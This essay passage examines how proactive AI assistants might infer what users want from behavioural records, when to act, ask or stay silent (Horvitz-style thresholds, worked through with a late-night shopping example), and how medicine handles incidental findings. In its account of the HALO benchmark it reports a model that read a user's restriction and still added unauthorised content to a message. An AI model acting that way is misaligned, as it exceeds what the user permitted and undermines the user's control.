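Suppose Ruth's and Derek's transaction records look the same. Each spends about $60 a week online between 11 p.m. and 1 a.m., at the same stores and on the same kinds of things. Ruth looks forward to the shopping all day and likes what arrives. Derek shops because he can't sleep, and most mornings he wishes he hadn't.

An assistant trying to tell regretful shoppers from content ones can update its odds with each purchase:

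odds of regret after n purchases = starting odds × rⁿ

Here r is how likely a regretful shopper is to make such a purchase, divided by how likely a content shopper is. The formula treats the purchases as independent. If both kinds of shopper buy in the same way, r is 1, and so is rⁿ however large n gets. After ten years of transactions, the assistant would be very good at predicting which store Derek will use next Tuesday, but its odds that he is a regretful shopper would not have changed.

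Looking at a different kind of behavior, such as returns, could help. Suppose regretful shoppers return 30% of what they buy and content shoppers return 10%. If Derek returns four of his next ten purchases, that is about 18 times as likely for a regretful shopper as for a content one. An assistant that started at even odds would put the chance of regret at about 95%. It could still be wrong, because some content shoppers order three sizes and send two back, and some regretful ones never get around to returning anything.

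The 30% and 10% figures also need a source. Kleinberg et al. suggest surveying a small sample of people about what they really want, learning how their answers correlate with their behavior, and applying the result to everyone else. A survey might find that 50-year-old pantry owners deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes mind much less. They also suggest comparing quick behavior, such as clicking on an article, with slower behavior, such as reading it to the end. When the two differ, the quick behavior is a poor guide to preferences.

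Neither method would distinguish Ruth from Derek while their records are identical. A survey of other shoppers would give both the same estimate, say a 40% chance of regret. To tell them apart, the assistant needs information from Ruth and Derek themselves, such as an answer to a question.

Kleinberg et al. think inversion can be useful without being perfect. Search engines improved when engineers realized that people click on the top results partly because of their position, and corrected for it. Even just accounting for uncertainty about whether its owner wanted the Doritos would have made the pantry more useful.

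### The Facebook audit

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) compares two of Facebook's ranking systems to look for an inversion problem. News Feed ranks posts from a user's friends, which people scroll through quickly. People You May Know suggests new friends, and people think more carefully about whether to add them.

In the US audit, 662 Facebook users shared their screens on a video call. Research assistants recorded the first 60 posts in each person's feed and judged the race of the person who wrote each one. Participants, who didn't know the study was about race, rated from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to see each friend's post. Of the participants, 436 also went through their first 60 friend suggestions.

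Among posts that participants wanted to see equally, those by people of their own race ranked 1.19 places higher in the feed on average. The researchers detected no such gap in the friend suggestions, and could rule out one larger than about 0.19 places. They repeated the audit with 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims, and found that posts by people of the user's own religion ranked 1.11 places higher. They again detected no gap in the suggestions, though with the smaller sample they couldn't rule out one of up to 0.84 places.

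The participants' own ratings hardly favored either group. For 104 of the Americans, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts each person had reacted to or commented on. People of the user's own race wrote 44.7% of the ten posts users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten in the feed, and 59.9% of the ten they had interacted with. The feed must account for part of that last figure, since people can only react to posts they see.

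Agan and colleagues attribute a feed's favoritism to automatic behavior. When people decide quickly, they rely more on gut responses, which include favoring people like themselves, and a feed trained on quick reactions picks up that tendency. In a separate survey of 300 users, respondents reported deliberating more over friend suggestions than over posts on all nine measures.

In the first lab experiment testing this idea, 981 people chose movies recommended by strangers, whose randomly assigned names signaled race and gender. People who had 15 minutes were 1.4 percentage points more likely to pick a movie if the recommender belonged to their own group. The difference was 3.1 points for people who had five minutes and a countdown that showed milliseconds. A program trained on the rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher, compared with about one place for a program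 trained on the unhurried choices.

The second experiment, with 753 white men, fits less well. It found no significant favoritism in either condition, and the estimated favoritism was slightly larger in the unhurried group. Yet the program trained on rushed choices was again more biased. Agan and colleagues explain that a program averages away the noise in individual choices, so it can reveal a tendency too weak to detect in the choices themselves. That makes sense, but it doesn't explain why training on the rushed choices produced more bias when the rushed people hadn't shown more bias themselves.

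The researchers concede that the Facebook comparison doesn't cleanly isolate automatic behavior, because the systems that rank posts and suggest friends differ in other ways and outsiders can't inspect them. Participants also rated posts by how much they wanted to see them, but suggested friends by how familiar they were. The audit is therefore better evidence that the feed departs from what users say they want than of why it does.

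### Engagement and stated preference in newer audits

Recent studies have rebuilt whole feeds around what people say they want. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose which values their feed should promote, and the resulting order of posts was uncorrelated with the order in the ordinary feed, which is based on engagement.

Users would not necessarily like the new feed better. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested this with feeds built from interviews about what people wanted. Participants preferred the interview-based feed 48% of the time and the baseline feed 29% of the time, and had no preference 23% of the time. When people filled in a structured form instead, the result was close to a tie, so how people are asked about their preferences evidently matters.

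Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, had 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 put together a news feed for an imagined person. The participants' feeds drew on more reliable sources than a feed designed to maximize engagement, and the participants found their own feeds more satisfying. But the study excluded people whose behavior matched what they said they wanted, so it can't show how common a mismatch is. People may also choose more high-minded news for somebody else than for themselves.

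Engagement provides some evidence of what people want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 Twitter users to rate tweets. Users rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement algorithm slightly higher overall than the latest tweets from accounts they followed, but they rated the political tweets it chose lower. Ranking by stated preference reduced anger and hostility, though it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

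All of these results concern feeds, where people can react without spending money or much effort. Buying something takes money and usually a few clicks, so purchases may track preferences more closely than scrolling does, though the difference is presumably smaller for impulsive one-click purchases.

### Inferring mood from phones and watches

If low mood might be behind the late purchases, an assistant could try to detect it. Most research on detecting mood uses data from phones and watches instead of bank records. People report how they feel several times a day, and a program tries to predict their answers from data such as movement, heart rate and sleep.

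The hardest test of a program is on people whose data wasn't used in training. In *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data*, Akre-Bhide, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained models on 195 people with depression and tested them on another 50. They measured performance by AUROC, which for sadness is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen moment when someone is sad than to one when someone is not. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The models scored 0.573 for sadness, 0.508 for happiness and 0.586 for feeling energetic, which was their best result. The score for sadness rose to 0.710 when the researchers kept only the answers "not at all" and "extremely."

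Knowing the person helps a great deal in predicting their negative feelings, but mostly because some people feel worse on average than others. Hammelrath, Rane and colleagues (2026) studied 242 patients in Berlin who rated their negative feelings from 1 to 7 (*Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect*). For patients already in the data, the best model was off by 0.596 points on average, compared with 0.600 for ignoring the sensors and guessing each patient's own average. For 24 new patients, the best model without any data from them was off by 0.857 points, compared with 0.874 for guessing the average of all the other patients.

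*Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults* also tested phone data against people's own averages. The data significantly improved predictions only for negative mood, and the study concludes that sensing works better as a supplement to self-reports than as a replacement.

Models usually do worse on a new group of people. In *GLOBEM Dataset* (2022), models for detecting depression did 7.6% worse on average on other datasets. Adapting a model to the new population can recover some of the loss. Kalpande, Shirke and Lone (2026), in *Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data*, reached an AUROC of 0.744 among students in six countries by fitting part of the model to each country.

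Whether a user wants to change their mood may matter more to an assistant than the mood itself. *PULSE* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2026) had language models query the phone data of 50 cancer survivors and predict whether they wanted to change how they felt. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on "yes" and "no" moments, was 65.1% with the phone data and past records, and 74.3% when the model could also read the person's current diary entry.

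If a user wants such help at one in five moments, and the program is equally accurate whether or not the user wants it, then at 65.1% accuracy about two of every three alerts would be false alarms. With the diary, nearly six in ten still would be.

### JARVIS-Bench

A November 2026 benchmark comes closer to what an assistant with memory would face. In *Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues collected 28 to 44 days of logs from 42 people, covering things like meals, work, shopping and bedtimes. The participants also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences, noted when they would have wanted an assistant's help, and described their moods. Language models then had to infer the participants' preferences, moods and wishes for help from the logs.

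| Task | Best score using the logs | Simple comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the preference questions as the person did | 55.0% | 34.8%, the average for models given no information about the person |
| Pick the moments when the person wanted help (F1) | 70.5% | 60.8% for always offering help |
| Say whether a mood was positive, negative or mixed | 69.9% | 63.4% for always answering "positive" |

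F1 combines how often a model's offers of help were wanted with how often the model offered help when the person wanted it. Participants wanted help at 111 of the 254 moments tested, so always offering help would score about 0.61. Several models did no better.

Behavior carries information about preferences. Seeing the full log raised the models' average accuracy by about 12 points, while adding a profile of the person raised it by only another 3.5. When the models also got a vague summary drawn from the person's survey answers, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, reached 73.2%. Real logs might be harder to interpret, because about half the events in these logs were synthetic, and the researchers had planted some of those as clues to the survey answers. When the researchers retested four models without the synthetic events, accuracy from the log fell by 2 to 11 points.

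The help task also asked models why the person wanted help. The model with the best F1 must have caught more than half of the moments when participants wanted help, but it matched the participant's own reason in only 27% of them. It often identified the moment correctly but got the reason wrong, and an assistant that makes this mistake could offer budgeting tips to someone who can't sleep.

In the mood task, the best model got 86 of 123 events right, eight more than it would have by always answering "positive." Zhang and colleagues tested only ten models on the help and mood tasks, from the Qwen, Gemma and GPT-5 families, so newer models may do better.

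### Serving what a person would endorse on reflection

Even an assistant that knew all about Derek's regrets would have to decide whether to act on what he wants when he shops at midnight or on the regret he feels in the morning.

The argument for siding with the morning Derek is that he uses an assistant to get what he wants, and his midnight purchases depend on how badly he is sleeping, which he wouldn't count as a reason to buy anything. If he thought it over calmly, with the bill and the unopened boxes in front of him, he would want to make fewer of these purchases. An assistant that treats each one as an instruction is therefore working against him by his own standards. On this argument, it should instead serve the wishes he would endorse after thinking them through with the facts in view.

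Kleinberg et al. use "preferences" in much this sense, for what people would choose if they chose more deliberately. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues add in *Human bias in algorithm design* that a person's behavior often supports different conclusions about what they want. Workers save more if the money comes out of future raises than if it comes out of their current pay. A program that inferred preferences from their behavior would conclude that the same workers like saving in the first case and don't in the second. Morewedge and colleagues also cite an experiment that paid Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks. Afterwards they used it 22% less and reported greater well-being, which suggests that some of their earlier use was only habit.

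One objection is that calm judgment has no special authority, since it is a state of mind like any other, with its own blind spots. People planning next week forget how tired they will be on Thursday. They also give answers that sound respectable. Netflix users fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream something sillier, which may be the better choice after a day at work. Kleinberg et al. accept that in familiar situations, with practice, automatic responses can beat deliberate ones. A parent who has done the household's shopping every night for years may well choose better by habit than with a spreadsheet.

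Considered judgment can also be morally worse than impulse. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck believes he ought to report Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and writes a letter to do it. Then he remembers Jim's kindness and tears the letter up. A defender of reflection can answer that with better information and more thought, Huck would have seen that the letter was wrong. That is probably true, but the judgment that counts is then one Huck never made, so somebody has to guess what he would have concluded.

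The other objection is that the assistant may be substituting its own view for the person's. A developer who disapproves of midnight shopping will easily imagine that Derek would disapprove too if he reflected on it. If Derek protests, the assistant can always conclude that he hasn't thought about it enough, and then nothing he says could count against its view. Kleinberg et al. admit that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. They also think that people explore too little, and that a recommender which corrected for this would have to override users and give them things they appear not to want. They may be right that people explore too little, but critics fear exactly this kind of overriding.

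A system that relies on behavior alone still reflects its designers' opinions. Somebody decided that the smart pantry should treat eating a food as wanting it, and that decision undid an arrangement the owner had made on purpose.

A better reply is to separate what a person has endorsed from what a program supposes they would endorse. The small bags, a savings goal and the remark "I wish I hadn't bought that" all came from the person, who can also take them back. An assistant that serves these wishes, and treats anything beyond them as a guess, has much less room to bring in its own views. It should still take behavior into account. Morewedge and colleagues oppose replacing behavior with stated preferences, because people often can't explain what they like. They suggest models that combine the two.

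This answers the charge of substitution better than it answers the doubt about calm judgment. Derek may have set his savings goal in a New Year's mood that was as temporary as anything he feels at midnight. It would help to know whether he stands by the goal at different times, including when he is about to buy something. If he does, the assistant can serve the goal without favoring what he wants at one time over what he wants at another. If he wants to save at noon and shop at midnight, and is content with each choice when he makes it, the assistant can't tell from his records which one to follow.

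## Choosing between acting, asking and saying nothing

An assistant that can't tell from Derek's records whether he really wants to shop at midnight can ask him. But a question would interrupt him, and he may not want to discuss his shopping with software. The assistant could also step in without asking, or leave him alone. Decision theory compares these options by combining the probability that he wants the help with how good or bad each outcome would be for him.

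### Horvitz's thresholds

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) made this comparison for LookOut, an experimental add-on to Microsoft Outlook. LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked whether the user wanted an appointment, or opened the calendar and filled one in for the user to correct.

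Let p be the probability that the user wants the help, given the evidence. If the assistant can only act or stay silent, there are four possible outcomes. Each has a utility U, a number for how good the outcome is for the user. The expected utility (EU) of each option weights its two outcomes by their probabilities:

EU(act) = p × U(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × U(act, unwanted)

EU(silent) = p × U(silent, wanted) + (1 − p) × U(silent, unwanted)

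Plotted against p, these are two straight lines, and they cross at a threshold p*. Let H be the harm of acting when the user doesn't want it, U(silent, unwanted) − U(act, unwanted). Let M be the loss from staying silent when the user does want help, U(act, wanted) − U(silent, wanted). Then

p* = H / (H + M)

and acting is better whenever p is above p*. The earlier rule for holding notifications, with its threshold of 1 in 11, is the case where M is ten times H.

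The threshold p* depends on the circumstances. It rises when the user is concentrating on another task, because an uninvited appointment window is worse then, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more by not getting help.

Asking usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but less good than providing help the user wants. It therefore tends to be best when the probability that the user wants help is in the middle of the range, with one threshold between silence and asking and another between asking and acting. LookOut's users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

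### Holding late purchases until morning

Suppose an assistant could hold purchases made after 11 p.m. until the next morning. (This would take more than read-only access to a bank account.) The utilities here are invented:

| | User wants the hold | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the purchase | 1 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Say nothing | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The figures for asking fit a user who answers truthfully and an assistant that does what the user says. The user then gets the better outcome, worth 1 or 0.9, minus the nuisance of the question, which is 0.2 for someone who wants the hold and 0.3 for someone who doesn't.

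The expected utility is p for holding, 0.6 + 0.2p for asking and 0.9 − 0.6p for silence. Silence is best when p is below 0.375, asking between 0.375 and 0.75, and holding above 0.75. If the assistant couldn't ask, it would switch from silence to holding when p reached about 0.56.

Three users fall in different parts of this range:

| User | p | Hold | Ask | Say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to work nights | 5% | 0.05 | 0.61 | **0.87** |
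| Has complained of regretted purchases | 60% | 0.60 | **0.72** | 0.54 |
| Has asked for the hold | 97% | **0.97** | 0.79 | 0.32 |

The second user complained about the purchases but didn't request a remedy. They may want a hold, a way to block a store's emails, or just sympathy, so it makes sense to ask. Asking the third user again every night would only be a nuisance. The remaining 3% allows for nights when that user has changed their mind.

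*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao et al., 2026), a survey of the field, wouldn't count the third user's hold as a proactive decision if the user had fixed the time and the action in advance. The assistant would just be carrying out a rule, like an alarm clock.

### When the cause is unknown

Most users with a night cluster will have told the assistant nothing about it. The assistant then has to average over the possible explanations:

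p = Σ P(explanation | cluster) × P(wants the hold | explanation)

The 17% for insomnia with low mood comes from the invented population of 1,000 users. The other figures are also invented.

| Explanation | Probability | Would want the hold | Contribution to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia and low mood | 17% | 70% | 11.9% |
| Night shifts | 25% | 5% | 1.3% |
| Children asleep | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Midnight sales | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |
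| Payments stamped in a batch | 8% | 10% | 0.8% |

The total is about 16%. At that probability silence is worth 0.80, asking 0.63 and holding 0.16, so the assistant should say nothing.

This shortcut assumes that an unwanted hold is equally bad for everyone. In fact it costs the discount hunter a sale, but costs nothing if the late timestamps come from batch processing. A more careful assistant would give each action a separate utility under each explanation and average those. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, do this for language models, and they value questions in the same way:

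value of a question = Σ P(answer) × (best expected utility after that answer) − (best expected utility now) − (cost of asking)

If the same action is best whatever the answer is, the first two terms are equal and the question isn't worth even a slight inconvenience.

Suppose the assistant asks, "Do you work nights?" A yes lowers p to 5% and a no raises it to 19%. Saying nothing is better than holding late purchases in both cases, so the answer is useless for this decision, even though it is informative about the cause. Asking whether the user has trouble sleeping is better, because a yes could raise p to 70% and make the hold worthwhile. Before subtracting the burden of asking, that question is worth about 0.04. Asking "Would you like me to hold late purchases until morning?" is worth about 0.11. The assistant can make this offer without knowing the cause or bringing up the user's sleep or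 mood.

Whether 0.11 is enough depends on how much the message would bother the user. At the annoyance levels in the example, an unprompted notification isn't worth sending. But if the user is already talking to the assistant about saving money, the annoyance of one more question might be only 0.05, which would make it worth asking whenever p is above about 7%. A 16% chance can therefore justify an optional question in that conversation but not an interruption at midnight.

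Facts that sound important may not affect a decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives language models planning tasks in which a person knows things the records don't show. In one task, a candy maker's records contain outdated prices for two syrups. Correcting the price of maltose syrup changes the best recipe. Correcting the price of glucose syrup lowers the best achievable profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe the same, so a planner gains nothing by asking about it.

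### Reversible actions and the worst error

An unwanted hold does less harm if the user can release the purchase with one tap. If this raises the utility of an unwanted hold from 0 to 0.4, holding is better than asking at probabilities above 50%, instead of 75%. If the utility rises to 0.6, an unwanted hold is no worse than an unwanted question, and asking is never the best choice. The assistant should then stay silent below 30% and hold above it.

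Some mistakes can't be undone by morning, such as holding the purchase of the last seat on a train or a refill of medicine. Suppose one unwanted hold in 100 is this bad, with a utility of −100, and the other 99 still have a utility of 0. The average utility is −1, so the assistant should now ask first unless p exceeds about 89%.

Above 89%, an assistant that looks only at averages would still hold purchases and occasionally cause a disaster. Tang, Cao and colleagues therefore add two limits that no expected benefit can override. The assistant may not take an action if the chance of a severe loss exceeds a set level, and it must have verified permission. It may ask for that permission, but a confident guess that the user would agree doesn't count. The assistant could therefore offer to hold purchases for the user who complained of regretting them, but it could never do so unannounced, however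 high p was.

*Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (Kaur, Raju and colleagues, 2026) recommends that designers weigh reversibility along with confidence and stakes, and separate low-risk suggestions from actions that commit the user to more.

An assistant that distrusted every estimate of p could instead choose the option with the smallest worst possible error. In the original example, holding can fall short of the best choice by as much as 0.9, silence by 0.7 and asking by only 0.3. The assistant would therefore always ask, even when it knew that the user worked nights, and this would soon become tiresome. Tang, Fan and colleagues use the same idea more sensibly, to measure how badly a plan could go wrong if the planner doesn't know a particular fact.

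Saying nothing tonight also lets the assistant ask or act next week, when it may have seen whether Derek returned what he bought. An unwelcome hold could lead him to disconnect his account. Tang, Cao and colleagues count the chance to observe and act later as part of the value of silence. The drawback of waiting is that Derek may buy things he regrets in the meantime.

### Whose utilities, and how well anyone knows them

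Horvitz's model is meant to serve the user, but the calculation works the same way with anyone's utilities. Suppose a provider that earns a commission on purchases sets the utility of silence at 0.9 even when the user wants a hold. Silence then has an expected utility of 0.9 at every p, asking is never best, and the assistant holds a purchase only when p is above 90%. Its silence at lower values of p would look like tact to the user.

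Letting users set the thresholds, as LookOut did, is a partial safeguard. Few people would want to enter probabilities, but they could choose between "never do this," "ask me first" and "go ahead."

The utilities are also hard to estimate. If leaving a contented shopper alone is worth 0.8 instead of 0.9, the threshold for asking rather than staying silent falls from 37.5% to 29%. Nobody can measure so small a difference in how someone feels about being left alone. But it changes the decision only for users near the threshold, not for the night worker at 5% or the user who asked for the hold at 97%.

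*PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that steps in only if the estimated chance that the user will accept its help exceeds a threshold, which depends on how bad missed help and false alarms are. The agent reasons for longer when the estimate is near the threshold. More reasoning may improve the estimate, but it can't determine how much the user minds an interruption.

It is reasonable to assume that a question bothers the user little in the case of LookOut, which asked about appointments. But a question like "Are you buying these things because you're feeling low?" reveals that software has been drawing conclusions about the user's mood, and it can hurt or offend even if the answer is no. The user may also not answer truthfully. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question in their experiments, though they warn that questions can draw out sensitive information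 and that frequent ones may erode trust.

Suppose the intimacy of the question lowers the utility of asking to 0.7 for users who want the hold and 0.2 for those who don't. Asking is then never the best option, and the assistant switches from saying nothing to holding the purchase when p reaches about 56%. With the less intimate question, it would have held a purchase without asking only if p was above 75%, so a more embarrassing question makes the assistant act without asking at a lower probability.

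Requiring verified permission prevents that bad result. The assistant can avoid most of the embarrassment anyway by asking about the hold instead of the mood.

### How often proactive agents choose well

*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, put ten models into simulated lives with email, calendars, chats and wallets. A model could just look around, alert the user, prepare something such as a draft, or carry out an action. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses and accepted 72.9% of those from Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model, and 69.8% of those from Claude Opus 5.5. In personal finance, the average acceptance rate across all ten models was 55.3%.

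Of the responses the annotators rejected, 61% came too early or went too far. The two best models left the user alone in about 30% of cases, while seven of the other eight did so in 5% or fewer. When Pei and colleagues compared Gemini 3.8 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro at the same moments, the Pro model intervened 29 percentage points more often. Its rate of acceptable interventions was about 6 points higher than Flash's, but its rate of acceptable silences was about 21 points lower.

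Looking things up first seems to help. Annotators accepted 59% of alerts when the model had read records or files, compared with 41% when it hadn't. But models don't always follow the restrictions they read. In one scenario, the user had authorized a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers." Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly that, while Claude Opus 5.5 retrieved the same restriction but added a name, a location and a request.

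The benchmark also treats all executed actions as one level, though they differ in how easily the user can undo them. An email is much harder to take back than a calendar entry.

Specialized training can improve the balance between helping and staying silent. *PASK* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows meetings, lessons and everyday conversations. Its objective is to maximize the value of its help minus a weighted penalty for intrusion. Each time someone speaks, a model called IntentFlow stays silent, helps at once (for example, by explaining a term), or consults its memory of the user before deciding. It has no separate option for asking whether the user wants help.

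Xie and colleagues tested it on 100 sessions, with 3,936 turns of transcribed speech. They scored the turns that called for help and those that didn't, then averaged the two results:

| Model | Turns that called for help | Turns that called for silence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntentFlow | 83.1% | 85.2% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.3% | 78.3% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66.5% | 88.0% | 77.2% |
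| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.9% | 93.4% | 66.2% |

Long conversations made the choice harder. Gemini 3 Flash's average fell from 85.6% in the first four turns to 70.8% in turns 57 to 60, mainly because it spoke up more often when it should have stayed silent. IntentFlow's average fell only from 86.1% to 81.8%. But IntentFlow had trained on other sessions from the same collection, so its advantage may not carry over to different settings.

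Users needed help in 42% of the turns in this test. An assistant that watches someone's bank account all day would be needed far less often. If help were needed at only 2% of moments and IntentFlow's accuracy stayed the same, about nine in ten of its interventions would be unnecessary.

In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) built Coco, an agent that watches a user's computer screen, decides whether to offer help or stay silent, and learns from that user's reactions. Coco treats a decision to offer help as right if the user accepts the suggestion and wrong if the user dismisses it. It also looks back for moments when it stayed silent and the user then got stuck or asked for help.

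Shao and colleagues first tested this on simulated users with four different attitudes to help. Before learning, the three underlying models had F1 scores between 0.12 and 0.19. After learning, the best version of each scored between 0.35 and 0.48. Simply giving the models the correct description of the user had produced scores of 0.27 to 0.39. False alarms increased from 4.7% to 24.9% for the version with the highest F1.

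Ten people then used Coco at their own computers for a week, and its average F1 rose from 0.199 to 0.515. On the first day, six of the ten got no helpful suggestions. These scores probably overstate Coco's performance, because they count a missed opportunity only if the user then asked for help. Everyone used the version that learns, so some of the improvement could have come from people getting used to it.

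One of the researchers examined what Coco had learned on their own computer. By day two, it treated a visible "TODO" in a document as a sign that help might be welcome. By day five, it helped when the user was filling in a TODO but stayed silent when they were only scrolling through the document. It learned when to help from the user's reactions, without anyone explaining why help was welcome in one case and not the other.

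If someone like Derek dismisses every offer of a hold at midnight, an assistant that learns this way will stop offering, even though he might have been grateful for the hold in the morning. Shao and colleagues warn that continual adaptation may reinforce undesirable behavior patterns, and they recommend letting users inspect, correct and reset what the agent has learned.

Current models are less good at asking useful questions. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues gave four models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers. The records left out some facts that would change the best plan and some similar-sounding facts that would not. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the similar-sounding ones. The strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, planned almost perfectly when it had every fact from the start, but when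 it had to ask, its first plan was unworkable in 58% of tasks.

Even when GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task in one group of large tasks, it learned only 37% of the relevant facts. The rules made this harder than an ordinary conversation, because the person would answer only questions about something specific, not open ones like "Is there anything else I should know?"

An assistant also can't count on people to correct its mistakes afterward. When 19 volunteers played the person who had the missing facts, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact needed to fix it. Someone whose purchase is held for no good reason may likewise cancel the hold without mentioning the night shifts.

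It helps to calculate the value of each question before asking it. Dong and colleagues tested this method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included rules under which the model asks until it is confident enough. With the calculation, a model asks more when a correct answer is worth more, whereas someone has to adjust the confidence rules to account for the stakes.

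In a game that mixed guessing animals with diagnosing diseases, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse when the penalty for asking questions was higher. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, which was worse than the score of 0 for never asking anything.

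## What medicine does with findings nobody was looking for

Applying Horvitz's thresholds requires a probability and a set of utilities, but a researcher who notices a shadow on a brain scan usually has neither. Medicine instead relies on rules that sort unexpected findings by type and on asking people beforehand which types they want to hear about.

*Anticipate and Communicate* (2013), a report by the US Bioethics Commission that advised President Obama, opens with the cases of two women. One was a medical student who had a brain scan for a study involving a memory test. The researcher noticed a mass, and the student credits the treatment that followed with saving her life. The other woman collapsed from over-hydration while running a marathon, and the emergency team discovered a small brain tumor. She and her doctors chose to monitor it rather than treat it. By the time of the report, she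 had lived with anxiety about the tumor for almost ten years, although it might never affect her health.

### Stumbling on a finding and searching for one

Wolf, Lawrenz and colleagues (2008), in *Managing Incidental Findings in Human Subjects Research*, define an incidental finding as one that may matter to a participant's health or reproductive decisions but lies beyond the aims of the study. Examples include the student's mass and the discovery, in a genetic study of a family, that a child's presumed father is not the biological father.

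The Bioethics Commission uses the term "secondary findings" for results that a doctor or researcher deliberately looks for, although they aren't the main purpose of the test. It calls the results of a broad test meant to reveal anything of interest "discovery findings".

An assistant could produce all three kinds of finding from one bank account. If it notices the late purchases while adding up a user's spending, the finding is incidental. If the developer has programmed it to check every account for late purchases, the finding is secondary. If the user asks "Does anything look off?", the finding is a discovery finding, which the user has at least invited.

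Wolf and colleagues and the Commission agree that researchers generally have no duty to look for findings unrelated to their study. Research aims at general knowledge, and a psychologist who scans brains may not be able to read a scan as a radiologist would. But the Commission expects researchers to plan for the kinds of findings a test is known to produce. By that standard, a developer who gives software two years of someone's transactions should anticipate patterns such as late-night shopping.

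A doctor who studies their own patients has a stronger duty, and must spot what a competent doctor would ordinarily recognize. An assistant resembles this doctor in one respect, since it works for the user, not science. Wolf and colleagues discuss a view that helps limit the duty, which is that participants entrust some aspects of their welfare to researchers and can expect care within the scope of that trust. Someone who links a bank account to save money has entrusted the assistant with their money, so it should notice a duplicate charge. It's much less clear that they have entrusted it with their sleep.

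### The tests for telling someone

Wolf and colleagues want researchers to check that a finding is real before telling a participant anything. This includes checking that the scan belongs to the right person and that the machine worked properly. If the researchers can't judge what the finding means, they should ask a specialist. In the night-purchase example, the pattern would fail the first check if the bank stamped payments in batches. An inference of low mood would fail the second, because the pattern may be real without indicating low mood.

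The remaining questions are how serious the finding is, whether the person can do anything about it, and whether they agreed to hear it. Expert groups have answered these questions differently. In 1999, a US advisory commission wanted researchers to return individual results only if they were confirmed, mattered significantly for health, and concerned a problem that doctors could readily treat or ease. In 2004, a working group on genetic results also required a relative risk above 2, meaning that people with the result are more than twice as likely to get the disease as people without it.

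The night cluster would easily pass the relative-risk test. In the invented population of 1,000 users, a harmful cause was about 13 times as common among users with the cluster as among those without it, but only 17% of users with the cluster had a harmful cause. The Bioethics Commission advises doctors to give patients the absolute risk, either alone or with the relative risk, because people easily misinterpret relative risk.

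Wolf and colleagues take a broader view of usefulness than the earlier groups did. They count information that a participant would probably find important, even if no treatment exists. Their recommendations for findings other than genetic ones come down to this:

| Likely net benefit of telling | What the finding reveals | What the researcher should do |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | A condition likely to be life-threatening, or a grave one that can be avoided or eased | Tell, unless the person chose not to know |
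| Possible | A grave or serious condition that isn't fatal and can't be avoided or eased, if the person would probably find the information important | May tell, unless the person chose not to know |
| Unlikely | Something of no serious importance to health, or whose importance nobody can determine | Don't tell |

Most patterns that an assistant can't explain belong in the bottom row, since nobody can tell from the record how important they are. The bar for contacting people is higher still if they never agreed to take part, as when researchers reuse old hospital samples. Wolf and colleagues suggest that researchers might then try to contact them only about findings in the top row.

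However, they wrote these rules for findings about bodies and genes, and set aside behavioral findings, such as signs of alcohol abuse in a teenager taking part in a brain-scanning study. They point out that behavioral findings can be harder to establish, and that the law may require researchers to report some of them, such as signs of physical abuse. They also exclude findings that would matter only to someone's diet or lifestyle. Applying the table to shopping habits therefore goes beyond its intended use.

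*The Right to Know* proposes a different test, under which researchers would report any finding the participant can be expected to understand well enough, even if it had no direct medical benefit. In one way this test suits an assistant better, because anybody can understand "most of your online purchases fall after 11 p.m." A 17% chance of a harmful cause is harder to take in. But the test excludes almost no trivial findings, and two years of transactions would give an assistant far too many understandable patterns to report.

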